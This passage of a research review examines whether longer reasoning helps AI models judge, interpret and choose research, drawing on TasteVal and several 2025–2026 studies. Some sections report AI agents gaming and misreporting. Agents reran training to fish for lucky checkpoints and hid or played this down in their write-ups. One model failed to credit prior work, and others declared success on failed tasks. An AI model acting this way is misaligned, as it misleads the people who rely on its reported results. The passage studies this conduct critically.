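If scores had been changing by 0.02 from one experiment to the next and a prediction missed by 0.01, the scaled error would be 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each error at 2 so that a few wild predictions wouldn't dominate the average.

Using the last score as the forecast gives an average error of 0.608, and using the best score so far gives 0.561. No forecaster could get below about 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that limit by running 24 experiments nine times each. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and that limit, so their error is around 0.41. A typical miss is therefore about two-fifths of the usual change between experiments. Forecasts this accurate can rule out some bad ideas, but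 they are often too imprecise to choose between two promising ones.

Prediction has improved slowly, with the error falling by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. On Jaffe and Sherburn's trend line, models wouldn't close 90% of the gap until October 2030. Over the past year, models have become much more efficient researchers, but their ability to predict scores hasn't improved comparably. They have probably also improved in other ways, such as choosing more informative experiments or learning more from the results. Each model made its predictions at one effort setting, so this test can't show whether longer reasoning made them more accurate. Bansal and colleagues' sweep is better evidence, and it found that longer reasoning made three models' predictions more accurate.

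### When is extra thinking worth the money?

Super-Think used less chip time to reach a given score, but each hour of the run cost more. The 53% increase in cost covers the tokens of all the models involved and the rent of the chip, which Jaffe and Sherburn put at $2.50 an hour. If spending builds up evenly over a run, then reaching the same score with Super-Think costs

1.53 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 1.11

times as much as with ordinary max effort. A laboratory would save about 28% of its chip time and pay about 11% more overall. For experiments this small, it would be slightly cheaper to think less and keep the chip running for longer.

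Super-Think would become the cheaper way to reach the same score once experiments cost more than about $5 an hour, the rent of two H100s. With eight H100s, it would cost about 17% less. These estimates are based on the cost of Opus 5.5 runs, which averaged $282. Super-Think cost 42% more, or about $400, which implies about $260 for ordinary max effort. Subtracting $100 for the chip leaves about $7.50 of tokens per chip hour with Super-Think and about $4 without it.

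This calculation is rough because the $282 average may cover different tasks from the cost comparisons. It also assumes that extra thinking would save the same share of time in larger experiments. If the true gain is nearer the bottom of the interval, Super-Think wastes money at any scale. Still, frontier laboratories run experiments on far more than eight chips, so even a modest saving in chip time could pay for many tokens.

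Switching to a better model gave a similar improvement for less money than longer reasoning. Super-Think was the only version of Opus 5.0 that Jaffe and Sherburn couldn't statistically distinguish from Opus 5.5, and it cost more than Opus 5.5. Yang and colleagues found a similar result in their mathematics test. Longer reasoning is more attractive when no better model is available, which is usually true for a laboratory already using its best model.

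Models may also have room to spend much more on thinking. An expert's attempt cost an average of $9,123, including salary, about 32 times the cost of a run with Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models might do considerably better if they could spend as much as the experts. But Super-Think increased spending by only about half, and a gain at that level doesn't show what a thirtyfold increase would do.

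The forum post *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that a researcher with enough taste wouldn't need new experiments at all, because it could infer everything it needed for the next design from experiments that others had already done. Jaffe and Sherburn's study can't test this, because its rules require the Researcher to use the whole chip budget. Super-Think also proposed about as many experiments as ordinary max effort did. The extra thinking seems to have made the experiments more productive, which is a much smaller effect than making them unnecessary.

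### Research without a score to aim for

TasteVal tests research in which success is a number, so it could be measuring skill at raising that number more than research judgment. Hall and Myers similarly describe AI research as a "much cleaner field" than their own when they introduce their test of political science proposals. Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They chose tasks that are easy to verify, with scoring that has little noise and usually takes less than ten minutes. They also attribute the progress so far mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization", such as tuning settings and adapting known methods.

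The tasks still require judgment. When the Researcher chooses an experiment, it can't check whether the choice is right, and a bad one may waste several hours of chip time. It gets a clean score afterwards, which helps it choose the next experiment. TasteVal therefore falls between solving a mathematics problem and choosing a research direction. Opus 5.0's improvement with effort is evidence that longer reasoning can help with these intermediate decisions.

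#### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested four of the tasks without the validation data or the scoring function, telling the Researcher only that its work would be graded on a hidden test.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier with the score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0, max | 1.12 | 0.54 |
| Opus 4.5, high | 0.14 | 0.057 |

Both multipliers fell by about half or slightly more. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, though the interval for Opus 5.0 barely includes no change. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts they were measured against had used the score and would presumably have been slower without it.

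In almost all of these runs, the model built its own test to replace the missing one. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess at the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and the resulting tests often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding what to measure is an important research judgment that the standard tasks leave out.

Without a score, effort might matter more, because the model has to work out what success means, or less, because a wrong guess about the goal would mislead every later step, however carefully the model reasoned. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't vary effort in this part of the study. They already have results for Opus 5.0 at max effort, so testing low and medium would take only 48 more runs, at six per task. Those runs would be one of the most useful additions to the study, because the same model would face the same problems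 with and without a way to check its progress.

#### Reading noisy results

Even on the standard tasks, models at high effort were worse than the best people at deciding whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs. For example, if repeated runs differed by 0.01, they would later ignore a gain of 0.005 from a single run. Fable 5.1 at max effort rarely repeated an experiment with a different random start.

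The model also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts typically changed one thing at a time. As a result, the model rarely abandoned an idea partway through. Reasoning alone can't show whether a single good result was luck, but it could lead a model to schedule a repeat run to check. At max effort, Fable 5.1's reasoning apparently seldom led it to do so.

#### New ideas and the choice of problem

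Jaffe and Sherburn had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes by originality. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings. A "composed" one combines published parts in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one contains a part that doesn't exist in the literature.

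None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 experiments, including failed attempts, sampled from the most efficient tenth of runs. Runs at least half as efficient as the experts mostly ended in composed submissions, while less efficient runs mostly ended in tuned ones. The models seem to have improved largely by getting better at combining known methods.

The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new method to prove worthwhile, when a good combination of existing ones already beats the starting point by a wide margin. So the lack of inventions is weak evidence that models can't produce them, but it means the gain from longer reasoning in this study came from making better use of familiar ideas. The published labels don't compare effort levels,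 so we can't tell from them whether longer reasoning led Opus 5.0 to more original work.

The study doesn't measure how well a Researcher chooses research problems, because every Researcher starts with a problem that someone else has chosen. The closest test would be expensive to run. A model would use different levels of reasoning effort to choose among several problems, a fixed team would work on all of them, including those the model rejected, and experts would judge which results had been worth having.

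### What the trend would mean for AI research

Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might speed up its own development. One possible outcome is a "taste-only singularity", in which better research judgment produces more capable AI with better judgment still, and each doubling of research speed arrives sooner than the last, even without other improvements. Whether this happens depends heavily on how quickly judgment improves as models become more capable. Under settings chosen in August 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's developers, judgment doubles about every 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted their own estimate of 4.6 points, the share of simulations with a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.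 They describe these results as naive extrapolations and not forecasts. The calculation assumes that the trend since December 2025 continues, that judgment improves as quickly in large parallel experiments as it does on one chip with a clean score, and that the skills they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve at the same rate. Hall and Myers's results are a reason to doubt the last assumption, since models' study designs improved much more than their choice of questions. The substitution also uses the trend across different models, so it doesn't show how much faster research would go if existing models reasoned for longer. The August settings are now out of date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in November because AI already seemed to be accelerating research more than they had expected. They now think that AI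 able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

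## Does longer reasoning help a model interpret ambiguous results?

TasteVal's Researcher gets a clear score after each experiment, but most research results need more interpretation. Suppose a language model trained on cleaned text makes fewer errors than one trained on raw text. A researcher has to decide whether the gap is larger than the usual difference between two identical runs, whether something other than the cleaning could explain it, whether one comparison is enough, and how strong a claim to make. AI agents doing real research have made mistakes in each of these decisions. There is much less evidence on whether longer reasoning prevents these mistakes, because studies of whole projects have rarely varied how much the agents reasoned.

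### Telling an effect from noise

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and neither had seen the SDPO paper. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

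When they struggled to make progress, both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, the best run of a method that doesn't help will on average beat the method's true score by 1.16s after five runs, 1.54s after ten and 1.87s after twenty. With a standard deviation of half a point, the best of ten runs would show an apparent gain of about 0.8 points.

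Careful researchers repeat runs too, but they report the average and the spread instead of the best result. In TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring noise this way, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

Longer reasoning might not have helped Sol and Fable 5, because their transcripts show both understood that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both models failed after noticing the problem, as did the models in *Tampered ML* that identified a flaw and still chose the flawed design. Owen and Bye compare models, not effort settings, so their results can't show whether more reasoning makes this behaviour more or less common.

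### Weighing rival explanations

Sol's result also shows how much a rival explanation can matter. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, so part of its gain could have come from longer training. Comparing scores after similar training times, and counting only the parts of the method that the task allowed, reduced the figure to 15%.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from their organisation's everyday work, including a pilot experiment that tested other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set the token limit in that experiment so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities, missing the simpler explanation that its own limit had caused them. Human researchers may make the same mistake, since a token limit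 could also explain part of the harm that Gong and colleagues attributed to longer reasoning about people's beliefs.

Reasoning for longer gives a model more chances to generate alternatives, and some indirect evidence suggests that reasoning models do consider more of them. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Reasoning models explored a wider range of hypotheses than non-reasoning models, whose ideas tended to resemble one another. But no model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that there is no effect), while human scientists did so more freely. This is a serious gap for interpretation, because the absence of an effect is often the main alternative explanation for an exciting result. The survey compared types of model, so it doesn't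 show what happens when one model reasons for longer.

### Knowing when the evidence suffices

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question was how to control a language model's persona, the character it adopts. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a prediction model for tables receives data that differ from what it was working with before.

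Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 at extra-high effort. Each had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate allowance for GPUs. They completed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the persona paper scored 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detector paper 1 (strong reject).

A major reason was that the agents drew conclusions from too little evidence. The detector agent rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, mostly using artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when its first quick test gave some positive results.

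A little arithmetic shows why the detector agent should have kept going. Let π be the probability that an idea works before anyone tests it, and let the test's power be its chance of detecting an idea that works. If the test wrongly detects an effect 5% of the time, then after a negative result the probability that the idea works is

π(1 − power) ÷ (π(1 − power) + 0.95(1 − π))

Suppose the prior probability π that a hypothesis is true is 50%. A negative result from a test with 80% power lowers that probability to 17%, which is a good reason to drop the hypothesis. With 30% power, the probability falls only to 42%. A model could do this calculation before running the test, so longer reasoning ought to help with this part of interpretation.

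A failed experiment can also mean that the researcher carried out a good idea badly. In Owen and Bye's test, Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments, even though the original SDPO paper had shown that the method works and was probably in the model's training data.

#### With and without reasoning

Kirgis and colleagues offer a rough comparison of reasoning levels. Before the main runs, they tried both questions with Opus 4.8's reasoning turned off. Those agents skimmed the literature, wrote much worse papers and stopped within a few days. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that more reasoning improved the results.

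Kirgis and colleagues also revised the agents' instructions and tools before the main runs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning. The original authors graded only the main papers. The improvements that Kirgis and colleagues describe are in reading and writing, and the agents without reasoning had the same main failures as the later ones. If more reasoning made the agents better at interpreting their experiments, the improvement was too small to stand out.

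A larger budget might not have produced more thinking. Neither main agent spent even half of its $3,000, although both could see how much remained. In earlier test runs at max effort, the agents often timed out. Kirgis and colleagues also gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol at its ultra setting, which coordinates several agents. It spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and again reported a negative result based on weak tests. Its evidence was more relevant in one way, because it used a dataset that contained real changes, while the Opus 4.8 agent had used artificial ones until a final set of experiments.

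### Reporting no more than was found

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and five times the main agent caught a false report from a helper agent before it reached the paper. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, complained that its heavy hedging made it hard to tell what the agent had done. The detector agent overclaimed despite its cautious wording, drawing a general conclusion that went far beyond its six failed approaches.

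The write-ups in Owen and Bye's study misled readers in a different way. They described the new methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on. GPT-6 Astra, which Owen and Bye believe had memorised SDPO, based its method on SDPO without mentioning it.

Other evidence suggests that such problems are common. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with US national laboratories, found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). An integrity defect isn't necessarily an exaggerated conclusion, so the share of papers that overclaimed could be lower. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which covers office tasks, reports that in one analysis Anthropic's Opus declared success in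 72% of its failures, compared with 84% for GPT-5.4 and 91% for Gemini.

A model can report its results honestly and still emphasise the wrong ones. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for Epoch AI's employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The main comparison is between models, so it doesn't show whether they would have revised their first attempts if they had reasoned for longer.

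### Tests that vary the length of reasoning

The whole-project studies largely don't settle how longer reasoning affects interpretation, but two studies of smaller tasks test it directly. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which they expected longer reasoning to make models perform worse. In the task closest to interpreting data, a model predicts a student's grade on a scale of 0 to 10, using details such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress. In the records of 500 students, study time has a correlation of 0.73 with grades, while several other details have little or none.

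A forecaster who uses a single detail in the best possible way has a typical error of

√(1 − r²) × the error from guessing the average grade every time

where r is that detail's correlation with grades. For study time this comes to 0.68, so relying on it removes about a third of the error. Relying on a detail that has no correlation with grades removes none.

When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades without reasoning, its predictions followed study time fairly closely. As its reasoning budget increased, they followed study time less and sleep and stress more, and its errors grew. This could be because a longer chain of thought has room for more plausible explanations, such as tired or anxious students getting worse grades.

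When the researchers asked for more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B improved and several models showed no clear trend. When models chose their own reasoning length, most results were flat or noisy.

The harm also largely disappeared when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades. Every model then made smaller errors, and for eight of the nine models the requested amount of reasoning made almost no difference. This version is closer to interpreting an experiment because the model has results to use, not just prior assumptions about students. So the study shows that longer reasoning led some models away from a sensible assumption when they had no data. It provides no evidence that longer reasoning made them better or worse at interpreting data.

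Experiment logs also contain many irrelevant details, and another of the tasks tests how models handle them. The model has to count the fruits when someone has an apple and an orange, but the prompt also includes irrelevant statements about probabilities. Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. Gema and colleagues noticed that models tried to use all the information in the prompt.

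All these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The closest test on 2026 models is Bansal and colleagues' study, in which more reasoning effort improved three models' forecasts. Those forecasts were about the effects of code changes, a familiar subject for the models, so longer reasoning could still lead them towards plausible but wrong causes on less familiar subjects.

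#### Choosing the better explanation

Abductive reasoning means choosing the explanation that best fits incomplete evidence. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) tested it with 160 very short stories. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The reader has to decide whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance (the correct answer).

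Seven reasoning models wrote more reasoning tokens on stories that people took longer to respond to, even after controlling for text length, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. This doesn't show that longer reasoning improves answers, because a hard story would slow people down and make models write more even if the extra reasoning didn't help. GPT-OSS-120B had the strongest correlation but was the least accurate of the models, at 82.5%, while DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate, at 89.4%, with a correlation of only 0.33.

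Arthur also ran an effort sweep on the same stories with one small model, GPT-OSS-20B.

| Stories | Correct at low effort | Correct at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest third for people (52) | 28 | 36 |
| The other 108 | 104 | 102 |
| All 160 | 132 | 138 |

High effort helped on the hardest stories, where the gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.022), and made almost no difference on the rest. This is probably the most direct evidence that longer reasoning can improve a choice between rival explanations. But the task differs from research because the stories need only common sense, the model doesn't have to come up with the explanations, and there is an answer key, since the writers deliberately made one explanation wrong.

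### Correcting a first reading or defending it

Longer reasoning can replace a wrong first reading with a right one, spoil a right one, or simply find more arguments for whatever the model thought first. If a is the chance that the first reading is right, c the chance of correcting a wrong one and h the chance of spoiling a right one, then accuracy after further reasoning is

a(1 − h) + (1 − a)c

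Further reasoning helps only if c ÷ h is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where a is the probability that the model's first reading is right, c is the probability that it corrects a wrong reading, and h is the probability that it replaces a right reading with a wrong one. If the first reading is right half the time, the model only has to be more likely to correct a wrong reading than to replace a right one. If the first reading is right 90% of the time, the model has to be more than nine times as likely.

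Arthur's results fit this pattern. On the hardest stories, the reported p-value matches a split in which high effort corrected nine answers and made one correct answer wrong. On the other stories, low effort had already got 104 of 108 answers right, so high effort could correct only four but could spoil many more. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that models abandoned correct answers sooner on easy mathematics problems.

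Gema and colleagues collected five answers to each logic puzzle, ranked them by length, and found that the longest tended to be less accurate. In these answers, models often doubted correct deductions and tested one possibility after another. But an answer may be long because the attempt had already gone wrong, and accuracy declined much less consistently when the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves.

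Agents on long projects seem more likely to defend their first interpretation than to doubt it too much. Kirgis and colleagues had separate AI reviewers criticise the drafts. One reviewer wrote in its final report on the detector paper that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's objection. The agents usually responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. The reviewers listed decisive problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Their own reviewer never accepted either paper, but both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether it recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

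Some agents also corrected themselves. After a harsh AI review, the persona agent compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned its main claim. When a repeat experiment seemed to reverse the detector agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger project in which agents wrote and reviewed one another's studies for twelve weeks. In its first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours.

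In the persona and detector cases, the agent changed its conclusion after running or checking something new. The agents in Maier's account also worked on small language models, so they could check every result by running code. Longer reasoning may therefore help most when it leads an agent to do another check rather than reconsider results it already has. ArchitectureIQ also suggests this, since its models had no new results to look at and rarely changed their answers at higher effort.

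No one seems to have tested yet how well a model interprets real experimental results at different levels of reasoning effort. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 experiments nine times each, which provides much of the data for such a test. A tester could show a model one run from each of two experiments, ask at several effort levels whether the difference is real, and use all nine runs of each experiment to judge the answer. The test should count false discoveries and missed effects separately, because otherwise a model that only becomes more cautious could seem better at reading evidence.

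## Can training make longer reasoning useful for research judgment?

The results so far may be mixed because longer reasoning is of little use for judging research, or because it is of little use to models that learned to reason on mathematics and code, as the training argument suggests. If the training argument is right, a model trained on research judgments should benefit more from thinking for longer. These judgments have no answer key, so researchers have tried using citations, publication decisions, reviewers' scores, the results of experiments and marking guides instead.

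Training can also improve a model's judgment without making its reasoning any more useful. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned predictor, for example, beat its untrained version by 25 points while answering directly. To find out whether training makes longer reasoning more useful, a study has to measure

(trained, long − trained, short) − (untrained, long − untrained, short)

where each term is the accuracy of a trained or untrained model that reasons for a long or short time. This takes four measurements, and most of the studies report two.

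### Citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same subfield and period for *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. In each pair, one paper had at least 8 more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. A model reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning and picks the paper it predicts has more citations. Training rewards correct picks the same way DeepSeek-AI rewarded correct answers in mathematics.

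As in *Tampered ML*, an answer counts only if it is right with the two options in both orders, so guessing scores 25%. Training raised the open model Qwen3-30B from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking at 81.6%. Some of the gain from this kind of training comes from answering more consistently. The smallest model rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and its first score was so far below 25% that it must usually have favoured one position or failed to give a usable answer before training.

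Critics say citation counts reward fame and fashion. To control for fame, Tong and colleagues tested the two Qwen3 judges on 541 pairs in which both papers shared a professor, a subfield and a publication quarter. Training still improved the judges by 8 to 12 points, both on these pairs and on 245 others matched closely by topic.

It is harder to rule out that the model learned to predict which papers would be fashionable. Training raised the 30B model's accuracy from 71.7% to 83.1% on papers from 2025, published after the training data ended. But the citation counts date from July 2026, when the papers were roughly 7 to 19 months old, which is too early to distinguish lasting importance from brief popularity.

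The judge's skill carried over only partly to new fields. A version trained on computer science alone gained 6.5 points in physics and 3.4 in mathematics, compared with 16.8 and 9.8 for the version trained on all fields. The computer science version may have gained less partly because it had about a tenth as many training pairs. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, which neither kind of training covered, the 30B judge trained on all fields gained 5.6 points, or nine pairs.

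These comparisons measure the effect of training, because the trained and untrained models both reason before they answer. They don't show whether the trained model would judge as well without reasoning first.

Tong and colleagues also used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator proposes several follow-up projects to a recent paper, the judge compares every pair of proposals, and each proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A panel of three AI models preferred the trained generator's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. A generator trained with a judge that had not learned from citations won 73.0% of the time. Since 50% means no improvement, the untrained judge accounts for about 73% of the gain, and training the judge on citations accounts for the remaining quarter or so. When the generator worked from papers published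 later in 2025, the untrained judge's share of the gain was 62%. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the results show only that other models predicted they would collect more citations.

### Publication decisions

Which journals publish which papers is also a record of past judgments. Researchers in the social sciences used this record to build a test in eight fields. In the test, a model reads a short research pitch and predicts which of four quality tiers it belongs to. In management, eleven frontier reasoning models averaged 31.1% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A majority vote of experts, drawn from 48 journal gatekeepers, was right 41.6% of the time. After fine-tuning on past publication outcomes, a model with only 4 billion parameters scored 59.2%. The best fine-tuned models in the other fields scored between 55.0% and 85.5%.

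Frontier models scored only slightly above chance even with reasoning, while fine-tuning a model with a few billion parameters made a large difference. We would expect this if the missing ingredient was a training signal. But the experiment doesn't show that the fine-tuned model reasons better, since it could have learned which topics and methods each tier of journal tends to publish. That would help an author choose a journal, but it could also lead a model to reject an important idea because it doesn't resemble past successes.

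The fine-tuned models were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. A laboratory could accept their quick verdicts when confidence is high and use longer reasoning or a human reader for the rest.

### Reviews and expert preferences

Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IDEAREWARD*, trained a model that scores research ideas without writing any reasoning. Two scores imply a probability that idea A is better than idea B:

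1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead in score means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the scores to make the known winners of 19,670 pairs as probable as possible. The pairs come from conference reviews, citations and artificial comparisons, such as an idea from a strong model against one from a weak model. Human experts did not directly label the training pairs, but they judged some of the tests.

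The better of two versions, with 8 billion parameters, picked the accepted submission over the rejected one 67.8% of the time and the more cited paper 72.4% of the time. GPT-5.5, given a fixed reviewing prompt, scored 58.0% and 58.8%. Guessing would score 50% on either task.

In a more practical test, IdeaReward and three other models chose the best of seven ideas for each of 60 topics. Two experts compared IdeaReward's choices with those of the other models, and the win rates leave out ties.

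| Opponent | IdeaReward's win rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward, a general scoring model | 81.6% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.8% | Borderline |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | No |

A small trained model that gave quick verdicts was at least competitive with much larger untrained models. But Xin and colleagues changed the training and the model together, and they didn't train a version that reasons first, which might do better still.

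Xin and colleagues' test also casts doubt on how well Tong and colleagues' citation judge generalises. The judge was the best of the 23 existing systems at picking the more cited paper, with 60.6%, but it scored only 51.6% on the review pairs. Tong and colleagues had reported up to 88.5% on conference papers, but their pairs set the top tenth against the bottom tenth, and the abstracts could mention results. Xin and colleagues allowed much smaller differences in review scores and described each idea only by its question, motivation, method and planned experiments. The judge seems able to tell the best finished papers from the worst, which is easier than choosing between two plausible plans.

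### Results of executed ideas

Running an idea tests it more directly than asking whether reviewers liked it. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns a score. In one task, a model proposes ways to improve the training of a small language model on mathematics. The standard recipe reaches 48.0% accuracy. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B on 256 ideas at a time, rewarding each idea with the accuracy it achieved, or zero if its code failed.

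The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each batch didn't improve consistently. Ideas that fail to run count as zero, so the average can rise just because more ideas run, even if the ideas are no better. If the ideas that ran always averaged 0.45, an increase from 56% to 76% in the share that ran would explain the whole gain.

The model's ideas also became less varied. In a second task, which involved training a small language model from scratch, 51 of 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes at the start, and 119 were by the end. Less variety can make the best idea worse even when the average idea improves. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of 128 will typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Training that raises the average by half a standard deviation but halves the spread lowers the best idea to about 1.8 standard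 deviations above the old average.

The model's reasoning became shorter during training, whereas DeepSeek-AI's model had reasoned for longer as it learned mathematics. Si and colleagues found that the ideas with the longest reasoning were less likely to yield code that ran than those with the shortest. They suspect that longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, which were harder to implement. If so, the reward discouraged long reasoning because the system couldn't carry out the resulting ideas, whether or not they were good, and a stronger coding agent would reduce this penalty. Si and colleagues also briefly tried rewarding longer answers and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear gain.

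Showing a model the results of earlier ideas worked better than training it on them. In a separate experiment, Si and colleagues left the model unchanged, put earlier ideas and their scores in the prompt, and asked for improvements. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics task to 69.4%, slightly above the best student solution in a Stanford course. On the second task, it cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the human record was 2.1 minutes. With GPT-5, the method also beat generating the same number of ideas without feedback. As in the forecasting studies, the models made good use of new facts.

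### Rubrics

Training can reward a research plan before anyone carries it out, by marking the plan against a rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and ten marking criteria from each of several thousand papers. One goal is to rewrite software documentation so that language models can use it, and one criterion for it is that the method must determine when to stop revising. The model being trained is given only the goal and writes a plan, which a frozen copy of the model marks using both the goal and the criteria. Plans are limited to 750 words so that the model can't raise its score by writing more.

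Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the plans a model wrote for 100 goals before and after training, and preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They found these plans sounder and more likely to succeed, but preferred them on feasibility only 36% of the time. Training with the rubric apparently made the model more thorough at the expense of simplicity.

The gains carried over to other fields. A model trained on medical papers improved on machine-learning goals by 15%, relative to where it started. On papers from eight mainly quantitative subjects, it did slightly better than a model trained on those subjects.

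Goel and colleagues also trained thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-4B. The thinking version needed more than twice the compute, but the two versions had very similar scores. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing whether training on research tasks makes reasoning useful, and it found no such effect.

Thinking made little difference before training either. Three AI models marked the plans, and the table shows the average share of criteria the plans met across the eight subjects, calculated from the paper's results.

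| Untrained model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.3% | 27.9% |

Rubric training raised the non-thinking 30B model's score to between 30.5% and 31.8%, depending on which papers it trained on. This increase is at least five times the gain from thinking, though the thinking and non-thinking models are separate releases that also differ in their earlier training.

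Goel and colleagues suspect that Qwen's thinking training concentrated too much on mathematics and code, the same explanation that Cooper and colleagues gave for their results in philosophy. If that is the cause, enough training on research plans should correct it, but this training may have been too short. After about 120 steps, the marks that the frozen copy gave the 30B model kept rising, while those from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4, began to diverge from them, so the researchers used the version from step 100. DeepSeek-AI restricted its use of preference rewards for the same reason. An imperfect signal may therefore limit how much a model can learn about reasoning, because training has to stop before the model exploits the signal's faults.

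### Quick and reasoned verdicts

Studies of scoring models separate the effects of training and reasoning more cleanly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two replies to ordinary chatbot requests. They used the same starting model, Qwen3-8B, and measured its performance with and without reasoning, both before and after training.

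| Judge | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.8% | 85.0% |
| Trained | 90.0% | 94.8% |

Reasoning added 5.2 points before training and 4.8 after, so by the formula at the start of this section, training didn't make it more useful. But reasoning eliminated 26% of the untrained judge's errors and 48% of the trained judge's, so by that measure training did make it more useful.

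More reasoning also helped when judges gave each reply a score from 0 to 9. The researchers separately trained three versions of the judge, which wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 reasoning tokens. The versions scored 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3 for agreement with the answer key, where 100 is perfect. Each doubling of length added about 2.8 points between the first two versions and 1.5 between the last two. Because each version was trained separately, reasoning length may not explain all of the improvement.

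These tests score judges against the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoning at high effort. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate that model's written reasoning, while the quick judges saw only its verdicts. When Liu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and rewarded only correct scores, the 8B judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b fell from 89.3 to 86.0. So part of the advantage came from imitating good examples of reasoning. For research judgment, the equivalent examples would be records of how experienced scientists weigh ideas. Citations and acceptance decisions don't contain that reasoning.

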